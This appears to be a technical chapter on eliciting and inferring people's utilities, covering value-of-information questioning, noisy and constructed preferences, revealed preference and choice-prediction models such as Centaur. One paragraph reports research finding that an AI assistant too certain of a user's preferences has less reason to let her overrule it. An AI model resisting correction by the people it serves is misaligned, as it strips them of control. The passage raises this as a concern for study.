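Hay and colleagues prove that a myopic adviser never asks a question when the best plan would stop, though the best plan may ask a different question. The adviser can still stop too early, because it can take several answers to change a recommendation. They also prove that the adviser is right to stop if it would still stop after any further answers it might receive. Boutilier's example does not meet this condition, because after one favourable answer the next question is worth 0.20.

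### What replaces exact planning

An adviser can stop when the expected loss from advising now is below the cost of a question, and should continue when some question has an expected value of information (EVOI) above its cost. When neither condition holds, the adviser has to plan sequences of questions, which can rarely be done exactly. With 100 yes-or-no questions to choose from, there are 8 million possible sequences of three questions and answers, and 64 trillion sequences of six. *An Approximate Nonmyopic Computation for Value of Information* (Heckerman, Horvitz and Middleton, 2013) uses the statistical properties of large samples to approximate the value of a long series of observations, where the usual myopic analysis values one observation at a time.

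The most direct improvement is to plan a few questions ahead. In Boutilier's example, an adviser who plans two questions ahead will start asking questions when each costs less than 0.05. Planning three ahead raises that limit to the full 0.075.

In some special problems, giving each choice a simple score produces the best plan. In the Pandora's box problem, a person pays to open boxes containing unknown prizes and may keep one of the prizes found. *The Gittins Index* (2025) gives an example where it is a mistake to start with the box that has the largest one-step gain. If the prizes are independent, the best plan is to open the box with the highest score, where a box's score is the value of a prize already in hand that would make opening the box just break even. *Cost-aware Stopping for Bayesian Optimization* (2025) adapts this idea into a stopping rule for expensive design searches, where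 the exact best plan is also impractical to compute.

The method doesn't carry over exactly to elicitation, because an adviser can recommend an option without having asked about it. Hay and colleagues give an example with three options. The first is worth −1.5 or 1.5, the second 0.25 or 1.75, and the third has a known value. Finding out the value of either uncertain option costs 0.2. If the third option is worth 0, starting with the first gives an expected result of 1.05, against about 1.01 for starting with the second. If the third is worth 1, starting with the second is better, at 1.20 against about 1.14. So no score that depends only on the option being investigated can always lead to the right question.

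Another approach is to do most of the planning before questioning the user. Boutilier trained a program to approximate V(b) for a problem with four outcomes and six decisions. The main stage of training took over three hours on a computer of the time, but choosing each question then took hundredths of a second. The approximation was crude, and the program often got stuck in loops or asked pointless questions.

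Learning a questioning policy by trial and error is still difficult. In *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026), a program asks a user up to five questions about how they like problems explained, and then a language model writes an answer. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train one language model to ask the questions, rewarding it only for how well the final answer suited the user. This reward makes it hard to tell which questions helped. On a set of mathematics problems, the model ended up asking every user the same questions.

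Their alternative learned from complete records of other users' preferences and chose each question by its one-step information gain. It averaged 80.8, compared with 68.5 for the trained model, on a scale where 0 is a generic answer and 100 is an answer written with full knowledge of the user's preferences. Information gain also avoids the problem in Boutilier's example, where the first question has no EVOI but yields 0.92 bits. However, it provides no stopping rule, so the program used a fixed budget.

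It isn't clear that the questions were worth asking. When the program asked nothing and assumed that every user had average preferences, it scored 72 to 82 on the four sets of problems. Five questions raised this by only 4 to 6 points, so most of the benefit came from information about other people. The comparison also didn't count the time users spent answering.

Other assistants built on language models do penalize questions, but they evaluate only one question at a time. The assistant in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) compares acting now with asking one question and then acting on the answer. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, compare the expected benefit of a question with the effort it demands from the user. Their method matched or beat the best hand-tuned rules in four domains, including flight booking and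 medical diagnosis. Such methods may stop asking too early when no single answer would change the decision but several together would.

### When the same answers guide many decisions

So far the adviser has made only one recommendation. If the agent will choose among the same three cars N times, each answer applies to all N choices. After the first answer, a second question costs 0.02 and saves 0.01 per purchase, so it is worth asking if the agent will make at least three purchases. In general, a question is worth asking when the number of uses exceeds its cost divided by its gain per use. Once the second answer has settled which car is best, a third question is not worth asking, however many purchases follow.

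More precision is useful when the options keep changing. Suppose each decision is between car A, worth w, and a different car whose value v is known and equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The adviser knows only that w lies somewhere in a range of width h, and uses the midpoint as an estimate. If the estimate is off by e, the adviser recommends the wrong car when v falls between the estimate and w. This happens with probability e and costs e/2 on average, so the expected loss is e²/2. Averaging over the range gives

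h²/24

per decision. Asking whether w is above the midpoint halves h and so reduces this loss to a quarter, saving h²/32 each time. With N decisions ahead, a question that costs c pays as long as

N · h²/32 > c.

The range worth aiming for therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, and each fourfold increase in the number of decisions justifies one more question. If each question costs 0.001, the adviser should ask three questions for a single decision and six for 64.

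An assistant that considers only the current task can miss this benefit. In an example from Wang and colleagues, asking about a seat preference carries a penalty of 0.15 and improves each flight booking by 0.05. The question isn't worth asking for one trip, but over four trips the improvement totals 0.20, which exceeds the penalty. In their simulation, which had 27 attributes per user and ran over 20 tasks, 34.4% of the unknown preferences worth asking about were worth it only because they would be used repeatedly. An assistant that considered only the current task learned 5% of these preferences, while one that also counted future tasks learned 80%.

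Learning more of a user's preferences does not always produce a better result. A planner that knew the users' hidden answers and future tasks learned only 45% of these preferences and achieved a better overall result. Over ten tasks, asking about everything scored 4.9 after subtracting the cost of questions, while asking nothing scored 6.3. Valuing questions by their benefit to the current task scored 6.66, and also counting future tasks scored 6.76, a difference that could be due to chance. The advantage of counting future tasks was clearer over 20 tasks among users who had at least one of these preferences, at 13.73 against 13.46.

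Eliciting preferences once, rather than for each decision, makes sense when one set of values will guide many similar decisions. In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, each participant answered about 40 questions, far more than in the prenatal program, but the answers shape a policy for allocating hearts to many patients. Even then, it may not be possible to learn preferences with full precision. The paper proves that if the adviser knows only that more of each attribute is better, finding the best option can take exponentially many comparisons. The researchers therefore assume that utility is a weighted sum.

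Asking each time reveals only what the current decision requires, and works better when preferences change. Suppose the traveller's seat preference has a 40% chance of changing between trips. An answer then stays correct for only 1/0.4 = 2.5 trips on average, however often she flies. It gains 0.125, which is less than the 0.15 cost of asking.

An assistant can also wait until a preference first matters, ask about it then, and count all its likely later uses when deciding whether the question is worthwhile. In Wang and colleagues' simulation, some preferences were worth asking about only because they would be used again. Even for these, the planner that was given the future in advance never needed to ask before the first task that used the preference. Asking sooner, in a long interview at the start, would have gained nothing and risked including questions about preferences that never mattered.

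## When answers are noisy, inconsistent or shaped by the question

Most of the calculations so far assume that the agent answers correctly. Real people misread questions, get tired and change their minds, and the way an adviser asks a question can influence their answers.

### What mistakes cost

Mistakes lower the value of asking "A or B?" in the car example. If a share e of answers is wrong, whatever the value of w, the EVOI is

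0.75(1 − e) + 0.25e − 0.6 = 0.15 − 0.5e,

because the car the agent names is worth 0.25 on average when she answers wrongly. The EVOI falls to zero when 30% of answers are wrong.

Even then, asking twice can help. The two answers agree 58% of the time, and when they do, they are right 84% of the time and the car she names is worth about 0.67. The two questions together therefore have an EVOI of about 0.04. This works only if the second answer is a fresh attempt. An agent who misunderstood the question, or who remembers what she said, will probably repeat her mistake.

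It also matters when the mistakes happen, because mistakes between options of similar value do little harm. Suppose the agent guesses when w is between 0.4 and 0.6 and otherwise answers correctly. She is wrong 10% of the time, but the EVOI is 0.14, compared with 0.10 if the same number of mistakes were spread evenly over all values of w.

An adviser can allow for mistakes by using a choice model for answers, often called a response model. To see why this helps, suppose w is 0.9 but the agent mistakenly says she prefers B to A. An adviser who treats this answer as a hard constraint rules out every value of w above 0.5. The adviser then asks "B or C?" and she correctly says C, which leaves only values between 0.4 and 0.5. C is best throughout that range, so the adviser recommends it and reports a maximum regret of zero, but the agent actually loses 0.3. The adviser never asked whether she prefers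 A to C, because her first answer appeared to imply that she prefers C.

An adviser who assumes that 10% of answers are wrong would give the values above 0.5 less weight but not rule them out. After the same two answers, asking "A or C?" has an expected value of information (EVOI) of about 0.024. If she says A, her answers form a cycle, because she has put B above A, C above B and A above C. No utility function fits all three answers, so treating them as hard constraints would leave the feasible set empty. Under the choice model, A now has an average utility of 0.68, and the adviser recommends it.

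### Confidence and response time

The adviser can also ask how sure the agent is. Zhang, Dao and colleagues (2026), in *Vibrotactile Preference Learning*, had 13 people compare vibrations from a game controller. Each person made 40 comparisons and rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 5. The program assumes that

P(agent chooses A) = Φ((u(A) − u(B)) / σ),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The noise level σ runs from 9 for the lowest confidence rating to 0.01 for the highest, with a small extra allowance for other errors. If A is better by 1 on the program's scale, the agent has about a 54% chance of choosing it when she is very unsure, 72% at the middle rating and nearly 100% when she is very sure. An unsure answer therefore hardly changes the program's estimates. A very sure answer acts almost like a hard constraint, so a confident slip can still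 do a lot of damage.

Response times provide similar information without an extra question, because people usually answer faster when they have a strong preference. The standard explanation is the drift-diffusion model, in which evidence builds up unevenly until it favours one option by enough. As *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) sets it out, the balance of evidence after time t is

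S(t) = v · t + random noise, where v = u(A) − u(B).

The agent chooses A if S reaches ½ first and B if it reaches −½ first. S rises by v per unit of time on average, so v equals the average final value of S divided by the average response time.

The agent chooses B by mistake about once in 150 times if v is 5, and about once in 22,000 times if v is 10. An adviser who sees only her choices would need a great many of them to tell these cases apart, but her average response time is half as long in the second case. This fits the finding in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) that response times are most useful when preferences are strong. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, prove a related result for utilities that are weighted sums. With choices alone, the error in the learned function grows exponentially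 with the size of the utilities, but adding response times makes it grow only polynomially.

In the car example, a quick "A" in answer to "A or B?" suggests that w is well above 0.5, so the adviser might recommend A without asking anything else. A slow "A" suggests that C might be better. *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) points out that many experiments already record response times. In its application to choices between sooner and later rewards, response times helped to predict what people chose.

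But people can be slow to answer for other reasons. A woman might think for a long time about a prenatal test because the decision is serious, even if she has a clear preference. The model also assumes that a fixed difference in utility underlies both the choice and the time taken, which is doubtful if the question itself influences what she wants.

### Disagreement between methods

A choice model can handle random mistakes, which tend to cancel out over many answers. It can't correct for a way of asking questions that shifts everyone's answers in the same direction, unless the adviser knows the size of the shift. Much of the evidence on people comes from health research. AI systems can be inconsistent too.

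Researchers use several methods to measure the utility of a medical condition. In a time trade-off, people say how much of their remaining life they would give up to be healthy. If someone is indifferent between ten years with the condition and eight years in full health, its utility is 0.8. With a rating scale, people place the condition on a line from 0 to 100. Parimbelli, Pistarini and colleagues (2017), in *Computer-Assessed Preference-Based Quality of Life in Patients with Spinal Cord Injury*, used both methods and the standard gamble with the same 71 patients. The median utility was 0.60 on the rating scale, 0.82 with the time trade-off and 0.85 with the standard gamble.

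Some disagreement between methods makes sense. A rating requires no sacrifice, and a person might give up years of life but refuse to risk immediate death. But the order of the methods shouldn't matter. In *The Utility Assessment Method Order Influences Measurement of Parents' Risk Attitude*, Finnell, Carroll and Downs collected utilities for 29 health states from 4,016 parents, randomizing which method each parent used first. For 19 of the states, the standard gamble gave significantly higher utilities relative to the time trade-off when the time trade-off came first. Parents therefore seemed more or less cautious depending on which method they used first.

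Two versions of the same method can give different results. In *Evidence of preference construction in a comparison of variants*, Brazier and Dolan (2005) tested two ways of finding the point of indifference in a standard gamble, with 58 people at a medical school. In the "ping-pong" version, an interviewer alternates between high and low chances of success. In the titration version, people mark the chances they would accept on a list that starts at 100%. For the first four health states, titration gave average utilities that were 0.04 to 0.14 higher. Everyone then switched to the other version for three more states, and the difference almost disappeared. Brazier and Dolan suggest that people's earlier answers influenced their later ones.

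The first number people see can also pull their answers toward it. In *Influenced from the start*, Augestad, Stavem and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned 484 people to one of 11 starting points for a time trade-off task valuing health states. Average utilities were 0.37 higher with the highest starting point than with the lowest, or 0.19 higher after the researchers excluded people who seemed not to understand the task. But the starting point had little effect on how people ranked the health states or on the differences in utility between them.

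The value people give a condition can also depend on which conditions they valued before it. Pinto-Prades, McHugh and colleagues (2019), in *Sequence effects in time trade-off valuation of hypothetical health states*, asked 1,197 people in Spain to value three conditions each. One condition involved some problems in all five areas of health the survey covered, such as mobility and pain. Its average utility was 0.591 when people valued it first and 0.437 when they valued it after two milder conditions. The share of people who considered it worse than death rose from 8.9% to 19.0%.

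Pinto-Prades and colleagues give two explanations. A condition seems worse just after a milder one, and people who have only a rough idea of their utilities still try to be consistent. Suppose someone could value a mild condition anywhere from 0.50 to 0.60 and a slightly worse one from 0.45 to 0.55. If they value the mild one first and say 0.52, they will put the worse one below 0.52, which rules out the top of its range. Randomising the order doesn't remove these effects from individual answers. The effects may be smaller in longer surveys, where conditions are harder to compare than when there are only three.

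Whether such shifts matter depends on the decision. In the simplified prenatal choice, testing is right for a woman who rates a miscarriage at 0.79 and an affected birth at 0.73, the averages among women who wanted prenatal diagnosis. Lowering only the miscarriage rating by 0.15 would reverse the recommendation, but an anchor that moved both ratings equally would leave it unchanged.

### Constructed preferences

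These results might only mean that utilities are hard to measure, but Slovic makes a more radical argument in *The Construction of Preference*, that people often form their preferences while answering. If so, there may be no stored utility for an adviser to find when the subject is unfamiliar. In a later book with the same title, Lichtenstein and Slovic describe people building preferences on the spot from whatever cues are available, including misleading ones.

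Much of the evidence comes from bets. In a Las Vegas casino, people chose between a fairly safe bet and a long shot. The safe bet had an 11/12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1/12 chance of losing 24. The long shot had a 2/12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10/12 chance of losing 5. Both were worth 9 chips on average, and people chose them about equally often. But when people named their lowest selling price for each bet, about 88% asked more for the long shot, including 87% of those who had chosen the safe bet.

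Random mistakes can't explain these reversals, because they should cause about as many in the other direction. At most about 11% of the people who chose the long shot asked more for the safe bet. According to Slovic, people setting a price start from the amount they could win and don't adjust it enough for the odds, whereas people choosing between bets focus more on the odds. Reversals fell from 41% to 24% when the prizes were things like restaurant dinners instead of money.

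Economists repeatedly tried to eliminate the effect, for example by raising the stakes. It finally disappeared in experimental markets where people repeated the task, received feedback and paid heavily for being inconsistent. So people can learn to give consistent answers, but this doesn't show that they had consistent preferences to begin with.

A middle position, which Brazier and Dolan attribute to the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff, is that people have stable, fairly general values but need time to work out what these imply for an unfamiliar question. Brazier and Dolan therefore favour longer interviews, with time to reflect, over large surveys.

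An adviser can also use several methods and check whether the results agree. Parimbelli and colleagues average the standard gamble and the time trade-off, which helps if the two methods err in opposite directions. But agreement can be misleading, because people adjust later answers to fit earlier ones. It is more useful to check whether each method's utilities lead to the same recommendation, because if they do, the adviser doesn't need to know which method is right.

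The adviser can also treat the agent as uncertain about her own utilities. Suppose her answers could put w anywhere from 0.65 to 0.85, depending on how the adviser asks. Car A is best throughout this range, so the adviser can recommend it. If the range is 0.5 to 0.7 instead, A and C are both defensible, and either one gives her at most 0.1 less utility than the best car.

The adviser can also stick to easy questions, far from the point of indifference, as the prenatal testing program of Chajewska and colleagues mostly did. This should reduce mistakes, which matters because the program treats answers as hard constraints. But easy questions don't remove every effect of the method. Preference reversals persisted even when researchers made one bet worth more on average than the other. The order of the survey in Spain also changed many people's answers about whether a condition is worse than death,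 though that sounds like a clear question.

### Options the agent cannot rank

Sometimes an agent has no preference to report. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of comparing two more people learning to read with two more people reaching the age of sixty. Many philosophers think rationality doesn't require a preference in every such case. Most decision theorists require only that the agent could fill in the missing preferences without contradicting the ones she has.

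Being unable to rank two options differs from finding them equally good. If an agent is indifferent between cars A and C, a £10 discount on A should make her prefer it, but if she can't rank them, she may still be unable to after the discount.

Incomplete preferences also differ from an adviser's ignorance. When an adviser knows only that w is between 0.55 and 0.65, further questions can narrow the range. But the agent's own values may not determine w any more precisely than that. She then prefers A to B, because A is worth more at every value in the range, but she doesn't rank A against C. An adviser who mistook this for ordinary uncertainty, with every value equally likely, would calculate that asking "A or C?" was worth 0.0125, even though she has no ranking of A and C for the answer to reveal.

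If the adviser insists on an answer, she may pick a car at random and pick the other one next time. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) prove in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* that a person in this position will look irrational to an AI assistant that learns from her choices. In the kind of model they study, an assistant has less reason to let someone overrule it if it is too certain of what she wants and considers her irrational. They point out that people who compare answers from language models usually have to choose one, even if they find the answers incomparable.

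A better questionnaire would let the agent say that she can't compare the options. The adviser could then rule out B and let her choose between A and C. Repeated choices would still need some care, because she might swap A for C and later swap C for a slightly damaged A, which she can't rank against C either. She would then have a car clearly worse than the one she started with.

### Preferences that change

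A correct answer can also go out of date. Suppose the adviser learns that w is between 0.6 and 0.7, and recommends A. Each year there is a 20% chance that the agent's tastes change completely, in which case w could again be anything from 0 to 1. A's average utility is still 0.62 after one year but just under 0.6 after two, so the adviser should then go back to recommending C or ask again.

Chajewska and colleagues suggest extending their method to include the probability that a patient's preferences will change, but call this philosophically controversial. One difficulty is that regret, and so what counts as near-optimal, depends on whether the adviser uses the present or the future utility function. Suppose a buyer's w is 0.3 now and will be 0.7 in a year. Car B has no regret by her present values but a regret of 0.4 by her later ones, while car A has a regret of 0.4 now and none later.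 Car C has a regret of 0.1 at both times, so it is a sensible compromise even though it is never her favourite. Averaging her present and future utilities would bring back the scale problem.

The problem is harder when the recommendation itself causes the change. Suppose w starts at 0.5, and owning A would raise it to 0.9 while owning B would lower it to 0.1. A buyer who takes A or B will end up thinking it was the best car for her, so her later satisfaction can't show that the advice was good. By her original values, C was the best car, and A and B were each 0.1 worse.

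Judging advice by the agent's original values removes the adviser's incentive to change them. But it would also penalize advice that helped someone discover what she likes, such as a test drive that taught her to enjoy speed. An adviser who expects such a change could describe it beforehand and ask whether she would welcome it, although her answer may depend on how the adviser words the question.

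## Inferring utilities from observed choices to predict later ones

An observer who only watches an agent's choices can't bias her answers with a badly worded question. Records of choices are also easy to get, since shops, clinics and websites keep them anyway. But the observer doesn't control which options the agent faces, so many of her choices may provide little information about the utilities in doubt. The observer also often wants to forecast what the agent will do next rather than recommend an action.

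### Choices as constraints

If an agent maximizes expected utility, the action she takes is worth at least as much to her as any other she could have taken. So if she takes d when d′ was available,

Σ [P(s | d) − P(s | d′)] · u(s) ≥ 0.

If the observer knows the probabilities, this is a linear inequality on her utilities, like the one we get from her answer to a comparison question. A choice from k options gives k − 1 inequalities. If she picks car C from the three on sale, the observer learns that w is at most 0.6, because she passed over A, and at least 0.4, because she passed over B.

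In the simplified prenatal choice, suppose a woman has a 1-in-500 chance of an affected birth, and the test replaces this with a 1-in-250 chance of miscarriage. If she has the test, then

(1 − u(miscarriage)) / 250 ≤ (1 − u(affected birth)) / 500.

Compared with a healthy birth, an affected birth must be at least twice as bad for her as a miscarriage. This inference depends on her beliefs about the risks. If she thought the chance of miscarriage was only 1 in 1,000, her choice would show only that an affected birth was at least half as bad as a miscarriage.

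Chajewska, Koller and Ormoneit (2001), in *Learning an Agent's Utility Function by Observing Behavior*, used inequalities like these to predict an agent's later decisions. Their method starts with a prior over utility functions, which could come from interviews with other people, as in Chajewska and Koller's work. It removes every function that the agent's choices rule out and draws a sample from the rest. For each sampled function, a program works out the agent's best action in the next situation. The forecast probability of an action is the share of sampled functions for which it is best.

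Suppose the observer has seen the agent choose A over B, so w is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.5 to 1. If she faces the same two cars again, the observer can be certain she will choose A, because she prefers A at every remaining value of w. But if she has to choose between A and a car worth 0.8 whatever w is, she will choose A only if w is above 0.8. The probability of that is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, so the observer doesn't yet know enough about w to be sure of this choice.

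Keeping a whole distribution lets the observer see how doubtful a prediction is. Hansen, Lok and Poulsen (2005), in *Learning Utility Functions by Imputing*, describe a related method that needs no prior and picks a single utility function, at the centre of the largest sphere that fits inside the feasible set. With one unknown number, this is the midpoint of the range, w = 0.75. The observer would then predict that the agent will choose the 0.8 car, and would be wrong 40% of the time without any warning.

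Inferring constraints is harder when a choice is the first step of a plan. The value of a prenatal test depends partly on what the woman would do after a positive result, and the observer may never see her face that decision. Suppose she would then choose between two outcomes with utilities u₁ and u₂. Reaching that point is worth max(u₁, u₂) to her, which isn't a linear function of the utilities. The 2001 method replaces this maximum with two linear bounds. The upper bound here is u₁ + u₂, as if she could have both outcomes, and the lower bound is 0, as if she got neither. The observer then assumes only that the upper bound for the action she took exceeds the lower bound for the action she rejected.

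These bounds never exclude the agent's true utility function, but they may rule out few others. If both outcomes have utility 0.9, for example, the upper bound is 1.8, which has no effect because utilities can't exceed 1. Hansen and colleagues therefore tried filling in the unseen decisions with guesses based on the ones they had observed, which makes the looser bounds unnecessary. In their experiments, this gave more accurate predictions from fewer observations, but a wrong guess can exclude the true function.

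All these methods also assume that the agent isn't using a similar program to predict the observer. If she were, she and the observer might forever revise their predictions in response to each other's.

### Allowing for inconsistent choices

If an agent chooses A over B one day and B over A the next, a utility function can fit both choices only if it gives A and B the same value. After enough reversals, the only function left may be one that gives every outcome the same value, which fits any behaviour and so can't be used to predict what the agent will choose. *Utility Extraction*, an overview on the Alignment Forum, notes that methods that assume consistent behaviour can therefore learn only trivial utility functions from many real decisions.

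*Learning a decision maker's utility function from (possibly) inconsistent behavior* (Nielsen and Jensen, 2004) proposes two algorithms that do not assume the decision maker's choices are consistent. They treat inconsistent choices as random deviations from the decision maker's true utility function.

To learn from such choices, the observer needs to know how likely each deviation is. The usual assumption is the noisily rational choice model, in which the probability of an action grows exponentially with its value:

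P(a | u) = exp(β · Q(a, u)) / Σ exp(β · Q(a′, u)).

Here Q(a, u) is the value of action a under utility function u, and the sum runs over all available actions. β measures how reliably the agent picks better actions. If β is 0, she chooses at random, and as β grows, she comes closer to always choosing the best action. With two actions, this is the logistic model that some of the questioning methods use.

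The observer combines this with a prior using Bayes' rule:

P(u | choices) ∝ P(u) · P(first choice | u) · P(second choice | u) · …

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmueller and Goodman, 2015) calls this approach inverse planning, because the observer starts with a model of how utilities produce choices and works back from observed choices to the utilities.

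Suppose the observer thinks that w is either 0.7 or 0.3, with equal probability, and that β is 5. If w is 0.7, A is worth 0.4 more than B, so the agent chooses A with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−5 × 0.4)) ≈ 0.88.

If w is 0.3, she chooses A with probability 0.12. So when she chooses A, the probability that w is 0.7 rises from 0.5 to 0.88. The probability that she will choose A again is 0.88 × 0.88 + 0.12 × 0.12 ≈ 0.79. If she does, the probability that w is 0.7 rises to 0.98.

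However often she chooses A, the forecast for her next choice cannot rise above 0.88, because she still makes mistakes. An adviser with the same evidence could recommend A almost without doubt. The strength of the evidence also depends on β. If the observer had assumed that β was 1, her first choice of A would have raised the probability that w is 0.7 to only 0.60.

### Behaviour over time

Inverse reinforcement learning applies the same reasoning to a series of actions, such as a driver's turns on the way home. The observer tries to infer a reward function, which scores each state or step. Q(a, u) is now the total reward the agent can expect if she takes action a and then acts well. Calculating this takes much more computation, because the observer has to solve the agent's planning problem for every reward function it considers.

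In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell worked out which reward functions make a given pattern of behaviour optimal. Many reward functions always do, including one that gives every state a reward of zero, so choosing between them requires a further assumption, which in the Bayesian version is the prior.

Real behaviour is also noisy. Brian Ziebart and colleagues dealt with this in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008) by learning a probability distribution over whole sequences of decisions, and applied the method to driving and navigation. In the simplest case, the probability of a route grows exponentially with its total reward. A driver choosing between two routes then takes the better one 73% of the time if their rewards differ by 1, and 95% of the time if they differ by 3.

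*Learning Objective Functions from Many Diverse Signals* (Milli, 2022) extends the idea to other kinds of human behaviour by treating each as a choice from a set of alternatives, even when nobody has listed them. An answer to "A or B?" is a choice between two options, and a route is a choice from all the routes the driver could have taken. An observer can therefore combine answers and actions in one calculation.

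### How many choices a forecast takes

Suppose an observer watches an agent choose repeatedly between car A and a different car each time, whose known value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If she never makes a mistake, each choice shows whether w is above or below that value. After n choices, the range left for w has an average width of 2/(n + 2). This is also the chance that her next choice will be one the observer can't predict with certainty. An observer who uses the midpoint of the range as an estimate of w will be wrong with probability

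1 / (2(n + 2)),

which is 5% after eight choices and 1% after 48. By contrast, an adviser who could ask whether w is above the midpoint each time would get the error below 1% with five questions. The observer needs many more choices because most of them involve cars that are clearly better or clearly worse than A.

Computer scientists have proved similar results about shopping. In their standard model, a shop sells d goods, and each day's prices and budget come from a fixed probability distribution. The buyer can buy up to one unit of each good, including fractions, and she chooses the best combination she can afford. The observer sees the prices, her budget and what she buys.

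Explaining past purchases is easy in this model, but predicting later ones is much harder. The economist Sydney Afriat showed that if any utility function that increases with each good can explain a finite set of purchases, then so can a piecewise-linear one in which extra units never become more valuable. But many such functions may fit the same purchases and disagree about the next one. Eyal Beigman and Rakesh Vohra proved in 2006 that if the observer assumes only that more is better and that extra units never become more valuable, no finite number of purchases can guarantee useful predictions. They also found that a further restriction on jumps makes prediction possible.

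In *Efficiently Learning from Revealed Preference*, Zadimoghaddam and Roth (2012) make the much stronger assumption that each unit of a good has a fixed value to the buyer, so she ranks the goods by value per pound and buys them in that order until her money runs out. If she buys all the coffee at £6 before any tea at £3, coffee must be worth at least twice as much to her as tea. The observer can then predict that she will also buy coffee first when it costs £5 and tea costs £4. But if coffee goes up to £9 while tea stays at £3, the observer can't tell which she will buy first.

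Their program keeps an upper and a lower bound on this ratio for every pair of goods. It doesn't need to know the value of any good, and the bounds need to be tight only where they affect purchases at the prices that usually occur. They prove that about

d² ln(d²/ε) / ε

purchases are enough to make the chance of a wrong prediction at most ε, with high probability. Balcan, Daniely and colleagues (2014), in *Learning Economic Parameters from Revealed Preferences*, reduced this to about d/ε and proved that no method can do substantially better. For ten goods and a 5% error rate, ignoring constants and logarithms, that is a fall from 2,000 purchases to 200.

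They also studied buyers with other types of utility function. The table leaves out constants and logarithms.

| How the goods combine | Purchases needed |
|---|---|
| Each unit has a fixed value (linear) | d/ε |
| Extra units of a good add less, in at most κ steps | κd/ε, if the observer knows where the steps are |
| Goods can partly replace each other (constant elasticity of substitution) | d/ε, if the observer knows how easily |
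| Goods are useful only in fixed proportions (Leontief) | A constant number |

In the last case, a baker who always uses two eggs for each cup of flour will buy them in that proportion, so one purchase reveals the recipe. If the observer instead saw the baker's utility for randomly chosen baskets, the limit Balcan and colleagues prove would again be about d/ε. Choices can therefore be more informative than utilities, because the baker has already found the best basket.

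An observer who can set the prices can learn a linear utility function exactly. The number of purchases the observer must see then depends on the number of goods and the precision of their values, but not on ε. Balcan and colleagues also allow for a buyer whose behaviour doesn't always fit the assumed type of function.

The guarantees for passive observers assume that future prices come from the same distribution as past ones. If coffee has never cost more than twice as much as tea, the observer may predict almost every purchase correctly and still be unable to predict what the buyer will choose when coffee costs three times as much.

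### Predicting without utilities

A forecaster can also learn to predict choices directly from records of what people did, without inferring utilities. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) built such a model, called Centaur. They collected data from 160 psychology experiments, with about 60,000 participants and more than 10 million choices, and wrote out each participant's session as text. They then trained Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B on these transcripts to predict the participants' responses.

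The team kept back 10% of the participants for testing and also tried Centaur on experiments that weren't in its training data. They compared it with Llama without the extra training and with specialised psychological models, such as models of how people learn from rewards. The table shows the geometric mean of the probabilities each model gave to what people actually did, converted from the models' scores.

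| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialised models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants, familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| Familiar task with a new story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| Three options to learn about instead of two | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logic problems | 19% | 15% | None available |

Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one of the familiar experiments. Changing the story from spaceships looking for treasure to magic carpets made little difference to Centaur's accuracy. In the three-option task, the specialised model scored only slightly above the 33% expected from guessing. The result for logic problems is less impressive. These problems came from a law school admission test whose questions normally have five possible answers, so guessing would score 20% if every response was a choice from five.

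The specialised models were also at a disadvantage because Binz and colleagues fitted one set of parameters to all the training participants and used it for every new participant. In the car example, this would be like a forecaster assuming that w is 0.5 for everyone and still considering A and B equally likely after watching someone choose A 20 times. Centaur's input included each participant's earlier choices, so it could adjust to the individual. The experiment therefore doesn't show how Centaur would compare with a method that infers each person's utilities.

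Wei Liu and Nai Ding argued in December 2025 that Centaur had overfitted, meaning it had learned patterns in the data instead of how people respond to a task. The Brighter Side of News' *New study challenges claim that AI can think like a human* describes how they altered the text of four experiments. One version removed the instructions, another left only the choices, and a third replaced the instructions with an order always to answer "J". Centaur's predictions got worse, but by less than they should have if it depended on the instructions. It still beat the specialised models on all four tasks without instructions or with the false ones, and on two of the four with only the choices.

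The order to answer "J" is a doubtful test for a forecaster. If someone has supposedly received that order but keeps pressing other keys, it is sensible to predict that they will keep ignoring it. The other results are more worrying, because if Centaur mostly continues patterns in people's earlier choices, it may fail when new instructions change people's goals.

Other critics accept that Centaur predicts well but deny that it explains anything. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls it a model of behaviour without cognition, and points out that it could probably learn to predict any data with enough regularity. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) discusses a task that separates people who plan ahead from people who repeat whatever was rewarded last time. Centaur reproduces real participants' mixture of the two, but has no explicit mechanism for planning. This matters less to someone who only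 wants forecasts, unless the situation changes in a way that planners would notice.

An ordinary chatbot is probably worse at predicting people's choices than the language model it is built on. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) introduces a collection of experiments with 208,021 participants and about 26 million responses. The Decoder's *Making AI chatbots helpful weakens their ability to simulate human behavior* reports that models trained only to predict text matched people's answers better than versions further trained as assistants. The gap was largest for models trained to reason step by step, and it grew with each generation of one model family.

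### When circumstances change

The case for inferring utilities is that they may stay the same when prices, risks or options change, even though the agent's choices don't. Suppose the maker of car A adds soundproofing, which raises its score for quiet from 0 to 0.5. The car is now worth

w + 0.5(1 − w) = 0.5 + 0.5w.

The agent will now choose the new version of A over the car worth 0.8 if w is above 0.6. If the observer knows only that w is above 0.5, the forecast probability of A rises from 0.4 to 0.8. The observer can work this out without seeing anybody choose the new version. Someone who had recorded only how often people choose A would need new data.

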